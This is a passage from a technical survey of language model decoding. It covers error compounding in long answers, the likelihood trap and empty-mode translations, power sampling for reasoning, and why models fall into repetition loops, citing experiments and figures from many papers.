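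| Part of the answer | Average effect of corrections | Average effect of corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | +8 points | −21 points |
| Last ten letters | +3 points | −16 points |

In this task, at least, mistakes in a model's own output cause further mistakes. Corrupting the text lowered the probability that the next letter was correct by more than correcting the text raised it. Per unit of change, the correctness of the whole prefix affected this probability about twice as much as the correctness of the last ten letters, so a mistake can still cause errors long after the model makes it.

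The experiment doesn't show why one mistake leads to more. Each letter of the answer depends only on one letter of the question, so a wrong earlier letter removes no information that the model needs. The model may use its previous letters to find its place in the sequence, so a wrong letter could make it lose its place. Or it may make more mistakes because the text so far looks careless. The second explanation would apply to base models in particular, since they learn to continue whatever kind of text they are given, but both are guesses.

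### How much harm does length do by itself?

A long answer may get worse even if everything in it so far is correct. Amit and colleagues estimated the effect of length by comparing positions with the same share of correct earlier letters. They did not vary length experimentally, and they describe the result as an association.

With an adjustment for earlier mistakes, the probability of a correct next letter fell by 43 points as the answer grew longer, and 95% of the fall came within the first 67 letters. Without the adjustment, it fell by 50 points. Amit and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the earlier text influences the rest of the answer, and that length itself does limited harm.

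Their curves suggest that this burden is heavy. For an entirely correct prefix, the estimated probability fell from 92% at the start of the answer to 23% at the longest lengths. For an entirely wrong one, it fell from 25% to 2%. These final values shouldn't be taken literally, since guessing would give 25% and few models produce the long, flawless prefixes needed for the estimate. But in this task the probability falls at least as much with length as with deliberate corruption. This decline with length also contradicts LeCun's formula, in which the error rate is the same at every position.

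### Does the model's confidence reveal the wrong parts?

If a model were less confident in its mistakes, a reader could find them and check only those. Amit and colleagues computed the confidence in each unit from the probabilities of its tokens, then measured how often a correct unit had higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating correct units from wrong ones, and 1 means every correct unit ranks above every wrong one.

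Within a single answer, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 when their confidence was used to rank the smallest units. Confidence ranked whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, significantly better. Asking the models to state their confidence worked worse than using the token probabilities. Reasoning made answers more accurate but made the ranking worse.

Calibration also got worse as the answers went on. When Amit and colleagues used the average token probability as the confidence, the calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start to more than 0.5 near the end. Skipped letters may again explain part of this error, because after skipping a letter, a model can be confident in later letters that the scoring counts as wrong.

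One way to adjust the scores is to use the model's accuracy at each confidence level on other answers to the same task. This reduced the error over most of the answer but made the ranking worse. The adjustment can correct general overconfidence, but it can't identify which unit is wrong.

### When mistakes should spread, according to theory

In some tasks, one wrong token spoils much of what follows, while in others it does only local damage. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes the difference to how strongly the parts of the correct output depend on one another. For two positions t and t′, the dependency kernel is

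$$K(t,t') = I(y_t;\, y_{t'} \mid \text{all other tokens},\, X)$$

where X is the prompt and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. In code, most links are between neighbouring tokens, such as a bracket and the one that closes it, so the large values lie in a band along the diagonal of the table. In a poem, a rhyme or an image can tie together distant lines, and the table is filled throughout.

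The theory starts from a version of LeCun's formula. Suppose that at each of L steps, even after a good prefix, the next token ruins the answer with probability at least ε. The probability F that the whole answer is acceptable then satisfies

$$F \le \gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L}$$

The factor γ is at most 1, and it shrinks as small early deviations make later errors more likely. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1,000, the second factor is 37%. If earlier deviations add a total of 1 to the error probabilities across the answer, γ is 0.61 and the limit falls to 22%.

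Majumdar then assumes that a deviation raises the error probability at a later position in proportion to the kernel value linking the two. If every pair of positions has a link of some minimum strength, γ must shrink exponentially with length. If the links reach only a fixed distance, γ shrinks at most exponentially. But Majumdar notes that γ can never shrink faster than exponentially for any task, so the second result does little to distinguish code from poetry. The theorem shows that this extra decay must occur in poetry but might not occur in code.

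The theory also explains why checking helps. If a verifier finds and repairs a deviation before the model continues, the deviation no longer affects later errors. In code, a program can check brackets and types as soon as the model writes them. But a word's fit in a poem may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet, in which case checking the prefix can't settle it.

Without a verifier, the theory assumes that later tokens can never bring an answer closer to the correct one, so it rules out recovery. It also describes only the task, not the model. In SALT's DNA translation task, the question determines every letter of the answer, so given the question, the letters carry no information about one another and the kernel is zero everywhere. Majumdar's account therefore predicts that errors won't spread, but corrupting the earlier letters lowered the models' scores by about 20 points. The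 spread of errors evidently depends on how much a model relies on its own previous text, as well as how much the task requires it to.

Majumdar's illustrations are weak evidence either way. They show more local links in programming and mathematics benchmarks than in news summaries and stories. But the outputs are only 32 tokens long, and the measure doesn't condition on other tokens, so two words can appear linked just because they share a topic.

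### Do facts get worse towards the end of an answer?

The evidence so far comes from puzzles and theory. For ordinary prose, it is mixed. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) checked each fact in model answers separately and found that the share of correct facts gradually fell as answers got longer. One explanation it considers is that staying factual gets harder as the model conditions on more text. But longer answers may also contain more obscure facts. A model that lists the ten best-known events in someone's life and then ten lesser-known ones will make more mistakes in the second half, even if no mistake affects another.

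Summaries partly avoid this problem because the model can read the source instead of having to remember obscure facts. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) studies summaries of long documents and reports that unsupported content tends to appear near the end. This agrees with SALT's finding that accuracy is higher early on, but it can't separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of length.

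By contrast, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in false claims towards the end of generated texts. The researchers grouped texts by length (up to six claims, seven to twelve, and more than twelve) and compared claims by position within each group. However, the longest texts, where compounding should show most, were too few to give statistically significant results at any position.

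Most of these studies didn't test base models. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) did test two, the small and medium versions of GPT-2, and found that errors in their probabilities for whole sentences grew faster with length than the average error per token would predict. Like the excess error that Arora and colleagues measured in GPT-2, this result is about probabilities and doesn't show how many of the sentences were false.

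## Why is the most probable text often bad text?

Texts with higher probability under a model are better only up to a point, a pattern called the likelihood trap. Searching for the mode, the single most probable text, is therefore a poor remedy for the drift in long outputs sampled at temperature 1.

### Where quality turns down

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) named and measured the likelihood trap in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They had a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model continue the first 20 words of news articles with 30 tokens. From a large pool of continuations, they selected 100 that covered a wide range of log probabilities, and 146 crowd workers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average quality rose with log probability up to −58.09, an average surprise of 1.9 nats per token, and then fell.

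For one article about a company's phone menu, the log probability was −229 for a continuation made of garbled names, −86 for a sensible sentence about leaving a message, and −23 for a continuation that copied the prompt.

The turning point is a rough figure. In the larger study in the same paper, raters agreed only a little more often than they would by chance (a kappa of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement). It also depends on the length of the text and on the prompt. Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay above it overall, though for some prompts a cutoff there would have excluded nearly half of the samples. Sampling at temperature 1 therefore rarely produces text above the turning point, but a search for the most probable text leads there.

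Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured the gap between human text and text generated by search. They had a GPT-2 model of similar size continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, then computed the perplexity of each kind of text under the same model. The last column is the logarithm of the perplexity.

| Text | Perplexity | Nats per token |
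|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Human | 12.38 | 2.52 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 2.57 |
| Temperature 1 | 22.73 | 3.12 |

At these rates, a 200-token text from beam search is about 10¹⁸⁴ times as probable as a human one of the same length. The beam-search texts were also bland and often got stuck in repetition. A better search would not help, because human text is far less probable under the model than the texts such a search would find. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more partial texts on one prompt, the model wrote nothing after the prompt.

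### Translation models and the empty output

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the same behaviour in translation, where they could identify the most probable output exactly. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so the search can discard an unfinished translation, and all its continuations, once it is less probable than a finished one. This makes exact search feasible, though slow. They ran it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German transformer.

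| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (10) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search did well because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an empty translation has only one token, the one that ends the sentence. Suppose that a model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the start, and gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of about 0.0008, so the empty one is more probable, although a sampler would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts. The effect should be strongest for long sentences, and the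 most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

Forbidding very short outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search returned many that were only a third to a half as long as the source. But when they fixed the length to that of the human reference, the most probable translations were good. Exact search, which finds them, scored slightly higher than beam search (a BLEU of 37.9 against 37.0, on the half of the sentences that exact search could handle under this constraint).

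### Why the mode is untypical even for a perfect model

The most probable text can be odd even when the model makes no error, though Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty translations as a model error. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a text consists of 100 flips, and the model gives heads a probability of exactly 60% at every flip. The most probable text is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result each time.

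| Sequences | Probability of each | Number of such sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Exactly 60 heads | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 8% |
| 50 to 70 heads | 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ to 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6.8 × 10²⁹ | 97% |

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 100 times. The all-heads sequence is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but it practically never occurs because so many sequences have about 60 heads. A machine that generated a trillion sequences per second would produce all heads about once every 500 years.

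A sequence with 60 heads has a surprise of 67.3 nats, which equals the entropy of the 100 flips, the average surprise of a sampled sequence. The most probable sequence has a surprise of only 51.1 nats. Information theorists call sequences whose surprise is close to the entropy typical, and when sequences are long, the typical ones have almost all of the probability.

A language model's most probable text likewise contains far more predictable choices than human text does. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that avoiding the predictable choice is a property of human language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers avoid stating the obvious, and note that natural text regularly moves from predictable words to less probable but more informative ones.

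The coin example shows that the mode is atypical, but not that it is bad. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example where the mode is better than almost any sample. The example is a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1/10 chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection makes ten spelling mistakes per story on average, and only about 3 in 100,000 of its samples have none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the probability that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is the most likely one.

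### One bad string against many good ones

Spelling mistakes take many different forms, so each misspelled story has a low probability. The most probable text becomes bad when the flaws are always the same. Suppose that 99% of pages are good and spread evenly over a million different texts, while the other 1% all consist of the same notice that the page has moved. Each good text has a probability of about 0.000001, and the notice has a probability of 0.01, about 10,000 times as high. A perfect model writes a good page 99 times out of 100, even though its most probable text is the notice.

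Yoshida and colleagues call such strings low-entropy distractors, and calculate that the more good outputs there are, the less noise it takes for a bad one to become the mode. In their setting, the noise consists of ten bad outputs, all equally common. If there are 20 good translations of a short sentence, the mode is still a correct translation as long as less than a third of the data is noise. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts for a scientific paper, a bad output becomes the mode once noise makes up more than 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data, and every collection of text has more noise than that.

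To see what the modes of real models look like, they made the exact search efficient enough for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 tuned on short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B (base model) | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B tuned on instructions) | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA-7B tuned on instructions) | 7.7% |

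Two findings support their explanation. The translation model's most probable output was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the model gave the empty output a lower probability for them. This is expected if, as sentences get longer, the number of good translations grows faster than the probability of the empty one falls. And when LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, so the probability of a good answer was not split among many texts.

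If distractors merely hide good texts, removing them should reveal a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by conditioning on length, which means searching for

$$\arg\max_y \; P(y \mid x, |y| = L)$$

where x is the input and L is the required number of tokens. Conditioning leaves the ranking of texts with that length as it was and removes all the others. With L up to 12, the modes of the translation and story models were almost always fluent and relevant once L was large enough for a complete sentence, and they gained detail as L increased.

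However, a 12-token text has little room to go wrong, for instance by repeating itself. The non-empty modes of LLaMA-7B had other faults, and often just repeated the prompt. For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues therefore used an approximate search, in which a classifier estimates whether an unfinished text will have the desired property once complete. This search found texts that were more probable than those from ordinary beam search and that human raters judged to be better.

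### Does good text have average surprise?

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turn the idea of typical sequences into a prediction about quality. Their expected information hypothesis holds that text seems human-like when its surprise is close to the entropy of natural language. With a good model q in place of the unknown true distribution, the condition for a text y is

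$$\bigl|-\log q(y) - H(q)\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

Below this range a text tells the reader too little, and above it a text is hard to process.

They tested the hypothesis on stories by a GPT-2 model and news summaries by another model, using seven ways of generating text. Five people rated each of 200 outputs per method and task. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The surprise of the human-written texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the entropy, while that of the worst-rated texts tended to be far below it. Texts whose surprise was within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the others.

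Having the average surprise may be necessary for good text, but it isn't sufficient. In the coin example, 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the average surprise but looks nothing like coin flips. Samples at temperature 1 have the model's average surprise by definition, but raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues liked them least. The ratings also provide more evidence about predictable text than about surprising text, because several of the methods that Meister and colleagues compared, such as beam search, look for probable text. Readers in the study by Basu and colleagues liked text that was more predictable than a human continuation, so the best average surprise may be lower than that of human text.

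### Is the model wrong, or is the mode the wrong thing to look for?

The two explanations predict different things about better models. If empty translations come from model error, they should become rarer as models improve, and some evidence supports this. In Stahlberg and Byrne's strongest system, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences, half as many as in the standard transformer. The end-of-sentence token was also the worst-calibrated token in the translation models that Kumar and Sarawagi studied. In one example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), a translation model ranked the empty output first, and the best of its ten most probable translations came tenth.

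If distractors are the cause, a larger model should not fix the problem for open-ended text. LLaMA-7B is much larger than any of these translation models, but its result is hard to interpret because the prompts used an instruction format it had not learned to answer. The instruction-tuned versions had far fewer empty modes, which fits both explanations, since tuning on complete answers removes the noise and also changes the model. A cleaner test would compare how often a model writes an empty output with how often empty outputs occur in its training data. If the two rates match, the model has learned the data correctly and the mode is bad anyway.

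Training does little to prevent either problem. Suppose that a model is perfect except that it assigns 0.5% of its probability to loops that nobody writes. Every human text then loses only 0.5% of its probability, which raises the log loss by a hardly measurable 0.005 nats per text. Yet if a single loop gets a fifth of that 0.5%, its probability is 0.001, far higher than that of any one human paragraph. Zhang and colleagues explain that log loss trains a model to give good texts a high probability, but does not ensure that every text with a high probability is good.

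Both explanations are probably right in part. With distractors, the mode can be bad however good the model is, and the light penalty for small errors explains how strings that people almost never write can also become the most probable. In either case, we can learn nothing about the mode from a calibration test on human text, because the mode almost never occurs there.

### Sharpening whole texts to improve reasoning

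Since 2025, researchers have used the probability of whole texts with more success. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability a base model gives each whole text to a power α above 1 and rescales the results. This is the same operation as Braverman and colleagues' correction for entropy (their 1 + λ is α here), so unlike a low temperature, it takes into account what can follow each token. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Sharpening moves samples only part of the way towards the most probable text, and for the 60% coin, α = 4 produces sequences with about 84% heads.

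The rescaling again involves the sum Z, which nobody can compute, but Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings method, in which Z cancels because only ratios of probabilities matter. Their program writes 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it at a low temperature. It then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{r(x \mid x')}{r(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

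where r(x′ | x) is the probability that the rewriting step turns x into x′. After ten attempts it adds the next 192 tokens. With unlimited attempts, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. With ten, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

A year later, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested a faster sampler for the same distribution. It extends many texts in parallel and occasionally replaces the less probable ones with copies of the more probable ones. The table gives both groups' results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA).

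| Method | MATH500, Karan and Du | MATH500, Talwar and colleagues | GPQA, Karan and Du | GPQA, Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 39.0% | 27.8% | 28.6% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 63.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Copying the most probable partial texts | – | 70.0% | – | 29.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | – | 35.4% | – |

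The last row shows the same model after training that rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems. Power sampling came close to the trained model in mathematics without this extra training, and did better on a set of programming problems (62.2% against 56.1%). But a low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain in mathematics. The two groups' results for ordinary sampling also differ by 11 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

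Other groups have since made the method faster or more thorough. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version that avoids repeated rewriting, which cuts the waiting time more than tenfold and keeps the improvements. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two chains of rewrites, one lightly sharpened and one strongly sharpened, and swaps texts between them so that the strongly sharpened chain doesn't get stuck.

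### What happens when sharpening works as intended

Talwar and colleagues doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution. In Karan and Du's procedure, a large α makes the program accept almost only more probable versions, so it moves towards more probable text instead of sampling. In the faster sampler, a group of 64 texts shrank to the equivalent of about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final group had only 6 different beginnings between them. The theory also seems to matter little, because a simpler method gave almost the same score in mathematics (fourth row of the table). Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts at a low temperature, and after every 64 tokens they kept the 4 most probable and copied them.

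They then tried to reach the power distribution properly by training the model itself to write according to it. The base model's outputs collapsed into overly short texts, so they report no score for it. The translation models had the same length problem. The approximate samplers avoid it only because they don't reach the power distribution. Karan and Du's outputs were even a little longer than ordinary ones (679 tokens against 600, for a related model tuned to mathematics).

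The instruction-tuned version of the same model had already learned how long an answer should be. With it, the faithful method scored 78.4% in mathematics and 41.0% on the science questions, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. With a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini, the faithful method scored 43.6% in mathematics, only two points better than low-temperature sampling and three points worse than the approximate sampler.

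### When does high probability go with quality?

These results agree with the older ones better than they seem to. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, quality rose with probability over the range where nearly all samples lie, and fell only beyond it. The approximate samplers rarely get beyond that range because they choose the more probable texts from those the model would write at a low temperature. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, states the premise behind this work, which is that the likelier continuations of one fixed prompt are also more often correct. The prompt has to be fixed because a text's total probability depends heavily on its length and subject. Karan and Du found that α = 4 gave the best results in mathematics, and note that maximizing probability is not necessarily the best way to reason.

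The task also matters. A mathematical problem has one correct answer, and wrong attempts are spread over many different answers, like the misspelled stories. Open-ended writing is closer to the case with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried sharpening whole texts for open-ended writing too. They drew samples at temperature 1, discarded those with a total probability above the turning point, and kept the more probable of the rest more often. In a study with over 38,000 paired ratings, this did worse than top-k, top-p and low-temperature sampling. When they compared pairs of texts with the same total probability, raters preferred texts written at temperature 0.7 to ordinary samples. So a low temperature must improve text in some way that total probability does not capture.

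Even in mathematics and science, the probability of a text is not the probability of its answer. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer through three different texts, each with a probability of 0.2, and a wrong answer through one text with a probability of 0.3. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.6, twice that of the wrong one. Sharpening with α = 4 raises each text's probability to the fourth power. The three correct texts then have a combined weight of 0.0048 and the wrong one has 0.0081, so the wrong answer gets 63% of their total weight.

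Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this in majority voting by comparing votes among eight ordinary samples with votes among sharpened ones, for three models on three sets of problems. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative case, it raised the total probability of correct texts but raised that of the strongest wrong answer more. The same α also barely changed the distribution for some problems and reduced it almost to a single text for others. Yang and colleagues instead weighted each ordinary sample by its rank among the samples for the same problem and limited the advantage of the top ranks. This reversed the losses and did better than a plain vote.

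## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

Many of the highly probable texts that a search finds are loops, in which the model keeps repeating the same words. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a model continue a passage about a lunar crater using greedy decoding. It soon wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and then repeated that sentence to the end.

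Models get stuck repeating themselves because of two problems covered in earlier sections. The model conditions on its own output, and the sampling rule favours probable tokens. When a phrase appears a second time, by chance or because greedy decoding picks it, the copy becomes part of the prefix. In human text, a passage that has already repeated itself is more likely than others to do so again, so a model trained on such text gives another copy a higher probability. With each copy, the model becomes less likely to stop.

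### How the probability of another copy rises

Here is an invented example. One human text in 1,000 is something like a log file that repeats a single line forever. In all other texts, a sentence repeats the one before it 1% of the time. A model that predicts this language perfectly gives these probabilities:

| Repeats so far | Probability that the text is the repetitive kind | Probability of another copy |
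|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Suppose one human text in 1,000 is repetitive, and each repeat is 100 times as likely in a repetitive text as in an ordinary one. Each repeat then multiplies the odds that the text is repetitive by 100. The model's probabilities are correct, so it is calibrated even inside a loop. If it samples at temperature 1, it gets stuck in one text out of 1,000, as often as people write such texts. The rising probability of repetition becomes a problem only when the model starts repeating itself more often than people do, because once it starts, it rarely stops.

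In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on walks through random networks of nodes. The walks headed for a goal but sometimes returned to the start. When 0.1% of the training walks only went back and forth between the same two nodes, the model's probability of returning to the start again rose towards 1 with each return. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

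Language models trained on ordinary text also show the effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Xu and colleagues took 3,000 sentences, a third from Wikipedia, a third from books and a third made of randomly chosen tokens, and repeated each one 100 times. They fed the results to a model trained on Wikipedia and compared each token's probability with its probability in the first copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities rose further with more copies, then levelled off. This self-reinforcement, as Xu and colleagues call it, was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which is the kind that greedy decoding produces.

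Only 0.02% of the sentences in that model's training text repeat the one before. The experiment with the walks shows that a rare pattern can be enough. But names, titles and set phrases recur throughout an encyclopedia, so the model may instead have learned to copy text in general.

### The parts of a network that copy

A transformer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If the text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

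*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that induction heads need two layers. A head in the first layer adds to the network's representation of "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, a head in the second layer can match it with that information and retrieve "Lovelace". Induction heads help a model predict human text, because a name that has occurred once will probably occur again. They also help to continue a loop, because each copy of a sentence adds another place to copy from. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that these heads come to dominate the model's output, so that other heads have little influence and the entropy of the prediction collapses.

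Induction heads may not fully explain repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares where induction heads and individual neurons linked to repetition are located in three models. In Gemma-2B, both were most common in some of the same layers, but Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no strong match. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words and their meaning instead of single tokens. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A model that can't repeat a sentence exactly might therefore still repeat its content.

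### Why greedy choice loops more than sampling

Suppose the model has begun to repeat a sentence. It gives 30% probability to the token that continues the copy and splits the other 70% evenly among 50 good alternatives, at 1.4% each.

| Rule | Chance that the model continues the copy |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 90% |
| Greedy choice | 100% |

The model is more likely to leave the loop than to stay in it, but no single way of leaving is as probable as staying. (In the previous section, the notice that a page had moved became the most probable text for the same reason.)

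Xu and colleagues measured how much the decoding rule affects repetition by counting repeated four-word sequences in 100-token continuations. The share of repeated sequences was 44.2% with greedy choice, about 1.5% with top-k or top-p sampling, and 1.1% in human text. They also argue that the models He and colleagues studied recovered from bad prefixes because they sampled at temperature 1, where one different token is often enough to break the match with the earlier sentence. Sampling can loop too if truncation is heavy enough, as in the boredom trap that Basu and colleagues described.

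The sampling rule doesn't explain why a repeat is the most probable option. Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation for hard problems. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training texts take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate an earlier fact 30% of the time. The model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, so it minimizes its log loss by giving each step 14% probability and the restatement 30%. These probabilities are calibrated, because each step comes next 14% of the time and the restatement 30%. But greedy decoding picks the restatement, which brings the model back to the same point.

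One experiment used walks on a network with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. With greedy choice, the trained model reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while guessing a branch would succeed in 20%. A higher temperature reduced the looping, but the model still had not learned which branch was correct. In a version whose training walks also tried wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

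Loops also appeared in a test where nothing was hard to learn. The training walks chose a branch at random each time, so a perfect model would give each branch a 20% probability. The trained model slightly preferred some branches, and these preferences persisted on later visits, so greedy decoding reached the goal in only 44% of cases, compared with about 99% for sampling. Copying its own earlier choices can't fully explain this persistence, because the branch the model ranked second, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits.

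### Training models not to repeat

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the log loss itself for repetition. Even when the preceding text was written by people, their model's top choice was a word from the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's top choice can repeat more often than human text does even when its probabilities are correct. If a word recurs in 60% of cases and the model gives it exactly 60%, the top choice is a repeat every time.

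Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens:

$$-\log q(x_t \mid s)\;-\;\alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - q(c \mid s)\bigr)$$

Here, s is the prefix, x_t is the correct next token, and C contains all the tokens already in the prefix except the correct one. In a second version, the model continues a human text by greedy choice, and training lowers the probability of every token in its continuation that is part of a repeated four-word sequence.

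The second version greatly reduced repetition in the model's generated text and kept its predictions on human text about as good as before. Perplexity was 25.64 for the ordinary model and 25.42 after 1,500 updates of the new training. With beam search, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats fell from 52% to 1.9%. Welleck and colleagues conclude that two models with the same perplexity can "exhibit wildly different generation performance". Human text rarely contains the prefixes that occur inside a loop, so log loss on human text hardly measures how well a model predicts after them.

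The first version makes next-token calibration worse by design. Suppose that a word from the prefix is the correct next token with probability r, and that the only alternative is a new word. The probability with the lowest total loss is then

$$q = \frac{r}{r + (1+\alpha)(1-r)}$$

With α = 1, the training teaches the model to give a word that is correct half the time a probability of only one third. In the experiments, this version raised perplexity from 25.64 to 26.91. The model repeats less partly because the training makes it underestimate legitimate repeats as well.

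Three years later, Xu and colleagues compared both versions with their own method, DITTO. The table shows results for greedy choice. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text.

| Training | Perplexity | Repeated four-word sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 25.68 | 44.2% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens | 26.98 | 28.3% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and own output | 25.95 | 7.6% | 0.48 |
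| DITTO | 24.33 | 22.0% | 0.77 |

The model with the fewest repeats had a modest MAUVE score because its text often had little to do with the prefix. Unlikelihood training made loops rarer but no easier for the model to leave. When Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to a model trained this way, a sentence's probability still rose with every copy.

DITTO trains a model on artificially repeated sentences, teaching it to halve a token's probability from one copy to the next. After this training, the probabilities fell as the copies accumulated. Perplexity also fell, which suggests that the original model had reacted too strongly to repetition even in human text, though the extra training may have helped in other ways. With greedy decoding, the model still repeated itself about 20 times as much as people do.

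Developers still train models on loops as examples of what not to write. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents, using preference training in which a looping transcription was always the rejected answer. This reduced the rate of loops by up to 87.6%, and the two models they released looped in 0.2% and 0.4% of cases. The researchers work for the company that makes the models, so independent tests would be useful. They report that a single looping request can nearly double the computing time for a group of requests, because the model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

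### How often newer models loop

Pipis and colleagues found that several instruction-tuned models rarely looped, which earlier work they cite attributes to larger models and better training data. Reasoning models loop more, perhaps because their training texts contain a lot of backtracking and restating. The researchers tested reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and one from the same family with 32 billion looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for the larger model that had produced its training texts. The small model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.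 Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

Duan, Pang and colleagues also tested base models in *Circular Reasoning* (2026). Their benchmark LoopBench has 700 problems chosen to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles with many steps. They ran the open models at temperature 0.6 with top-k and top-p truncation and a mild penalty on tokens that had already appeared.

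| Models | Loops on LoopBench | Loops of whole statements | Loops on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 16–22% | 0.2–2% | 0–3% |
| 5 instruction-tuned models | 18–25% | 0–3% | 0–3% |
| 12 open reasoning models | 15–62% | 4–45% | 0–10% |
| 6 commercial models, with and without reasoning | 5–23% | 0–5% | 0–3% |

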